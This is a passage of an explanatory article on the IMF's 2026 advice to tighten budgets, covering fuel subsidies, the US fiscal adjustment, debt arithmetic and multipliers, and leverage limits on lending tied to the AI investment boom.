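A medium-term plan also lets a government decide now and make most of the cuts later. The US Congress did this in 1983, when it raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67. The change first affected people who turned 65 two decades later, so it took almost no money out of the economy in the 1980s. A plan of this kind is credible if it is already law and hard for future politicians to reverse, and much less credible if it only promises to find unspecified savings in five years.

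Georgieva's October policy agenda recommended raising revenue, spending more efficiently and managing public money better, according to ThaiPublica. The October Fiscal Monitor, "Taxing Better to Boost Growth", focuses on taxes that distort economic decisions. Valdes argued that removing such distortions would increase economic activity and so ease fiscal problems. Many countries, for example, let companies deduct interest but not dividends from taxable profit, which rewards borrowing. Ending that advantage could raise revenue and give companies, including those that build data centers, less reason to borrow.

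### Energy subsidies

Expensive oil has led many governments to subsidize fuel or cut fuel taxes. The average cost so far is about 0.5% of GDP, but Valdes told Xinhua that it could reach 1% to 1.5% if governments fully protected consumers from higher prices. In April he called such measures costly, regressive and hard to unwind, according to the Miami Herald's *The IMF just issued a warning governments did not want to hear*.

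Fuel subsidies are regressive because people who use more fuel receive more of the money. A subsidy of 50 cents a liter is worth $1,000 to a household that uses 2,000 liters a year and $150 to one that uses 300.

Subsidies also raise prices for everyone else. If a war removes 4% of the world's oil supply, consumers together have to use 4% less, and the price rises until they do. If half of them pay a subsidized price and use as much as before, the other half have to use 8% less, which takes roughly twice the price increase. IMF modelling in April produced a similar result, in which subsidies in half the world could double the shock for the other half.

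The IMF prefers limited, temporary help for those who need it most. Bankowski, Che and colleagues (2026) gave similar advice in *War Shock Requires Disciplined Fiscal Reaction*, a few weeks into the war. The advice is economically sound, but some governments don't have reliable records of who is poor, and a fuel tax cut takes effect at once. An expiry date for the tax cut would at least limit its cost.

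### The tightening the United States needs

Among countries with widely known IMF estimates, the United States needs the largest fiscal adjustment. In February 2026, after their regular review of the US economy, IMF staff said the country needed fiscal changes worth about 4% of GDP, or about $1.3 trillion a year, to put its debt ratio on a declining path. They recommended a primary surplus of about 1% of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Staff Urges U.S. Fiscal Changes Equal to 4% of GDP*.

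Most of the money would come from higher federal revenue and changes to entitlement programs such as Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. The staff also wanted protection for poorer households. They estimated that cuts to Medicaid and food assistance, combined with higher tariffs, would reduce the real income of the poorest third of households and increase poverty.

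Valdes used the same 4% figure in April, but described it as the amount needed just to stabilize the debt ratio. An adjustment of that size would be among the largest peacetime adjustments in modern US history, according to a Fortune article reposted by Ubirata Online.

The outlook has since worsened. In October the IMF forecast a US deficit of 8.5% of GDP in 2026, up from its April forecast of 7.5% and from a deficit of 7.1% in 2025, according to *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The IMF's figure includes state and local governments, while the 5.8% forecast in February by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, covers only the federal government.

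As a rough check, the debt equation used earlier implies that a total deficit of about 4.8% of GDP would keep the US debt ratio steady. A deficit of 8.5% is 3.7 points above that, close to the IMF's estimate. But if interest still costs 4.3% of GDP, as in 2025, the primary deficit is about 4.2%, and reaching a primary surplus of 1% would require reducing the deficit by a little over 5 points. The February estimate may therefore be too low for the goal IMF staff set.

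Other advanced economies also have wide deficits. The IMF expected them to borrow 5.2% of their GDP in 2026, the most since 2021. It raised its forecast for France's deficit from 4.9% of GDP in April to 5.4% in October, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Data Show U.S. and France Face Fiscal Strain*.

### Emerging and low-income economies

The IMF separately advised emerging and developing economies to rebuild buffers while financial conditions are loose. Many could still sell bonds easily in October, commodity exporters were earning more, and some poorer countries had regained access to international markets. Dabla-Norris and Valdes warned that these conditions might not last.

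Suppose a government has to repay $5 billion of dollar bonds next year and can sell new ten-year bonds today at 7%. If it waits and its yield rises to 9%, it will pay an extra $100 million a year for ten years. Borrowing early means paying interest on money it doesn't need yet, but removes the risk that nobody will lend next year. Dabla-Norris and Valdes recommended that this group manage its debt better and reduce its fiscal vulnerabilities.

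The IMF recommended that low-income countries strengthen their tax systems and spend more efficiently. A country that collects 11% of GDP in taxes has little to cut without closing schools or clinics, so raising revenue is usually more realistic. Valdes added that these countries have to prepare for oil shocks and extreme weather, which can make food shortages worse.

### How stronger budgets would help

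Smaller deficits should lower the term premium, because investors have fewer bonds to absorb and less reason to fear inflation or default. In the earlier illustration, each 1% of GDP added to the deficit raised yields by 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, a lasting deficit cut of 2% of GDP would lower yields by 0.4 points. A government with debt at 126% of GDP would eventually save 0.5% of GDP a year in interest, on top of the original cut. If investors believe a government's plan to reduce its deficit, yields can fall before the cuts begin.

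Budget cuts reduce rollover risk more slowly than longer maturities do. In the earlier example, a government with 30% of its debt maturing this year had to sell bonds worth 35% of GDP. Cutting its deficit from 5% to 2% of GDP lowers that only to 32%. If half as much debt matured each year, the government would have to sell only 20% of GDP in bonds, even with the larger deficit. But selling more long-term bonds tends to raise long-term yields. A smaller deficit eases this problem because the government has fewer bonds to sell in total.

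A smaller deficit would help a government most after an AI correction. Suppose lenders become nervous when a government's deficit exceeds 9% of GDP, and a correction reduces tax revenue by 1% of GDP. A government that started with a deficit of 8% would then be at the limit and couldn't increase spending. One that started at 4% could still spend another 4% of GDP on unemployment benefits, tax rebates or support for banks. Nobody knows the real limit, which gives governments another reason to stay well below it.

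### Limits on borrowing against AI

Along with the fiscal advice, Vamvakidis and Wu suggested limits on leverage and liquidity mismatches in AI, private credit and other nonbank finance. A fund has a liquidity mismatch when it may have to pay out money faster than it can sell its assets. They also suggested capital and concentration requirements on banks' exposure to these sectors.

A sectoral capital requirement makes a bank hold more capital against one type of loan. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to data center developers and must hold capital of 8% against the value regulators assign to the loans. It needs $0.8 billion if regulators count the loans at their full value, and $1.2 billion if they count them at 150% of that value. With $1.2 billion, the bank could lose 10% of what it lent and still have some of that capital left.

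A concentration requirement limits the size of a bank's exposure. If a bank with $7.2 billion of capital may lend AI companies no more than half that amount, its limit is $3.6 billion. If it lent that much and lost a third of it, it would lose only a sixth of its capital.

These rules address an AI correction more directly than budget policy does, though regulators would first have to define an AI exposure. A loan to a data center developer clearly counts, but a loan to a power company whose largest new customer is a data center is harder to classify. Strict rules for banks alone could also push more lending to private credit funds, so the IMF's advice to limit leverage outside banks is necessary too. If regulators raised requirements after AI shares had fallen, banks might cut lending just when companies needed it.

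### Why sound budgets would not prevent a correction

AI share prices depend on the profits investors expect from AI, and a government can't create those profits by balancing its budget. The US government had a budget surplus in 2000, and internet shares still crashed. Balancing the budget also wouldn't end circular financing or stop hedge funds and individuals from borrowing to buy shares.

Tighter budgets could enlarge the boom for a while. If they lowered bond yields, investors would apply a lower discount rate to AI profits and hyperscalers could borrow more cheaply. Share prices would rise, and could then fall further if profits disappointed. This is a reason to limit leverage at the same time, because the main argument for lower public debt is that it lets a government do more after a crash.

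### Whether tightening lowers the debt ratio

Spending cuts and tax increases usually slow growth, because they leave households and companies with less money to spend. The fiscal multiplier is the effect on GDP of each dollar of this tightening.

If a government with debt of 100 and GDP of 100 cuts spending by 1, and this lowers GDP by 0.7, tax revenue falls by 0.28 and the deficit shrinks by only 0.72. Debt is then 99.28 and GDP 99.3, so the debt ratio is still almost exactly 100%. After a year, the government has made a painful cut and can show voters almost no improvement in the ratio.

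The second year is better, because a permanent cut keeps reducing the deficit. This table leaves out interest and ordinary growth, and assumes that the government loses 40 cents of revenue for each dollar of lost GDP:

| Debt ratio after | GDP falls by 0.7 and recovers by year three | GDP falls by 0.7 and never recovers | GDP falls by 1.5 and never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 100.0% | 100.0% | 101.1% |
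| Two years | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100.7% |
| Three years | 97.4% | 98.5% | 100.3% |

In the first year, the ratio falls only if the multiplier is smaller than

1 / (debt ratio + revenue lost per dollar of GDP)

The limit is about 1.1 for a country with debt at 50% of GDP, 0.7 at 100% and 0.4 at 200%. The governments that most need to reduce debt are therefore the most likely to see their debt ratio rise at first.

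Europe's debt crisis showed the dangers of tightening budgets. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh found that early in the crisis, European economies grew about one percentage point less than forecast for each 1% of GDP of planned tightening. Greece made deep cuts and had a large part of its debt written off, but its economy shrank by about a quarter, so its debt ratio still rose from less than 130% in 2009 to about 180% in 2014.

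The countries that went through it have much stronger budgets now. Greece had a primary surplus of 4% of GDP in 2024, adjusted for the business cycle, well above what it needs to stabilize its debt. An article reposted by EACCNY, the site of a European-American business chamber in New York, put the adjustment Portugal needed at only 0.5% of GDP. According to the article, the improvement came from the tightening and reforms in the countries' rescue programs, although the programs had design flaws and Greece's adjustment was very long. Cheap loans from other European governments also helped, but no lender is large enough to do the same for the United States.

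The United States in the 1990s is a happier example. Congress raised taxes and limited spending early in the decade, the budget moved into surplus in 1998, and federal debt held by the public fell from almost half of GDP in 1993 to about a third in 2001. A technology boom also raised tax revenue, so the budget measures explain only part of the improvement. But because the government acted during the boom, it had plenty of room to borrow when internet shares crashed.

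Broader evidence also suggests that timing matters. In the April 2023 WEO, IMF staff found that the average fiscal tightening had a negligible effect on the debt ratio. Tightening was more likely to reduce debt when the economy was growing and financial markets were calm. The central bank's room to cut interest rates also matters. In the early 2010s, policy rates in many countries were already close to zero, so central banks could do little to offset budget cuts. In late 2026 they could lower rates, or at least avoid raising them. A single euro area country gets less of this help because the European Central Bank sets one rate for the whole area.

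### Tightening while growth depends on AI

Critics can reasonably object that the AI boom is supporting the world economy, and that adding the drag of fiscal tightening would be dangerous if the boom faltered. The IMF expected the US economy to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to the Associated Press. If Congress made the whole adjustment of 4% of GDP in one year and the multiplier was 0.7, GDP would be 2.8% lower than otherwise, enough to cause a recession even if AI shares did not fall.

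A slower plan avoids that but leaves governments with more debt later. Tightening by 0.5% of GDP a year for eight years would reduce growth by about 0.35 points a year at first. Starting from a gap of 3.7 points, the debt ratio would still rise by about 12 points before it stabilized.

The IMF's reply to the objection is that most economies don't need more public spending, because AI investment and expensive energy are both adding to inflation, and that weaker public demand would help central banks. This makes sense for the United States, but is less convincing for countries that import energy and have little AI industry, where tightening would slow an already weak economy. But if AI shares crashed before a government began to tighten, the government would have to either support the economy with debt already high or cut its budget in a recession.

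US officials propose faster growth instead as the answer to the debt problem. Georgieva said that growth helps but "cannot deliver fast enough the necessary adjustments" (Lawder, 2026, *IMF calls for US to cut deficits amid bond woes*). The arithmetic supports her. To keep the debt ratio steady with a deficit of 8.5% of GDP, the US economy would have to grow by more than 7% a year in money terms. If AI raised growth from 4% to 4.5%, the deficit that keeps the ratio steady would rise only from about 4.8% to 5.4% of GDP. Higher growth would also bring in more revenue, but the benefit would build up over many years and disappear if Congress spent the money.

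### Yields driven by energy prices

Jason Wu attributed more than half of the rise in yields since the war began to energy prices. Budget cuts can't reopen the Strait of Hormuz to bring those prices down, so even a very credible budget plan would probably reverse less than half of the rise in yields.

Weaker public demand would also lower inflation somewhat, which could bring down expected policy rates, but ending energy subsidies would at first raise measured inflation. A government that followed all of the IMF's advice could therefore see consumer prices jump before its borrowing costs fell. Withdrawing the subsidies gradually, with payments to poorer households, would reduce the political damage.

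The case for fiscal tightening is stronger where bond yields include a clear premium for fiscal risk, as in France. A credible French budget could narrow the gap between French and German yields even if energy prices stayed the same.

### The cost of waiting

IMF officials argue that delay makes the eventual adjustment more painful, but the direct effect of delay is smaller than this suggests. In the earlier example, a country with debt at 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 5% and nominal growth of 4% needs to improve its primary balance by about 2% of GDP. If it waits ten years, its debt rises to about 120% of GDP and the required adjustment to about 2.2%.

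The danger is that lenders will demand higher interest rates as debt rises. If the rate is 6% after those ten years, the country needs an adjustment of about 3.3% of GDP instead. If lenders suddenly lose confidence, it may have to make that adjustment in a single budget. The urgency of adjusting therefore depends on how investors behave, which is hard to predict.

Valdes accepts this uncertainty. He said that "tipping points are unknown", but that the longer governments wait, the more likely they are to have reached one, according to Dow Jones' *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To* (2026). That is a good argument for reducing deficits early as a precaution, but it doesn't establish how much a government should cut this year. Japan has carried debt of more than 200% of GDP for years without a crisis, while Britain's 2022 crisis began when its debt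 was around 100%.

### Political obstacles and the US response

Valdes said before the October meetings that a majority of countries were considering more spending, contrary to the IMF's advice. European governments want stronger defenses, aging populations need more health care and pensions, and climate change requires new investment. Spending cuts would hurt identifiable people immediately, while voters would not see the main benefit, which is avoiding a crisis.

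High debt also creates pressure on central banks. 李 reports that the IMF warned that politicians facing large interest bills and elections may press central banks to help finance the government or tolerate higher inflation. Fear of this alone can raise the term premium.

The US Treasury's response in October was mixed. Georgieva said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent recognized that the deficit and debt were too high, but one of Bessent's counselors dismissed the IMF's work, recalling "how messy their forecasts have been in the past", according to International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back* (2026).

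The IMF's forecasts do change a lot, as its estimate of the 2026 US deficit did between April and October, but in that case the earlier forecast was too optimistic. The concern about US debt also doesn't depend on the IMF alone. The CBO projects that, if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, passing the record of 106% set in 1946.

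The fall in yields since October has made it easier for governments to wait, but they still have to refinance older, low-interest debt at much higher rates.
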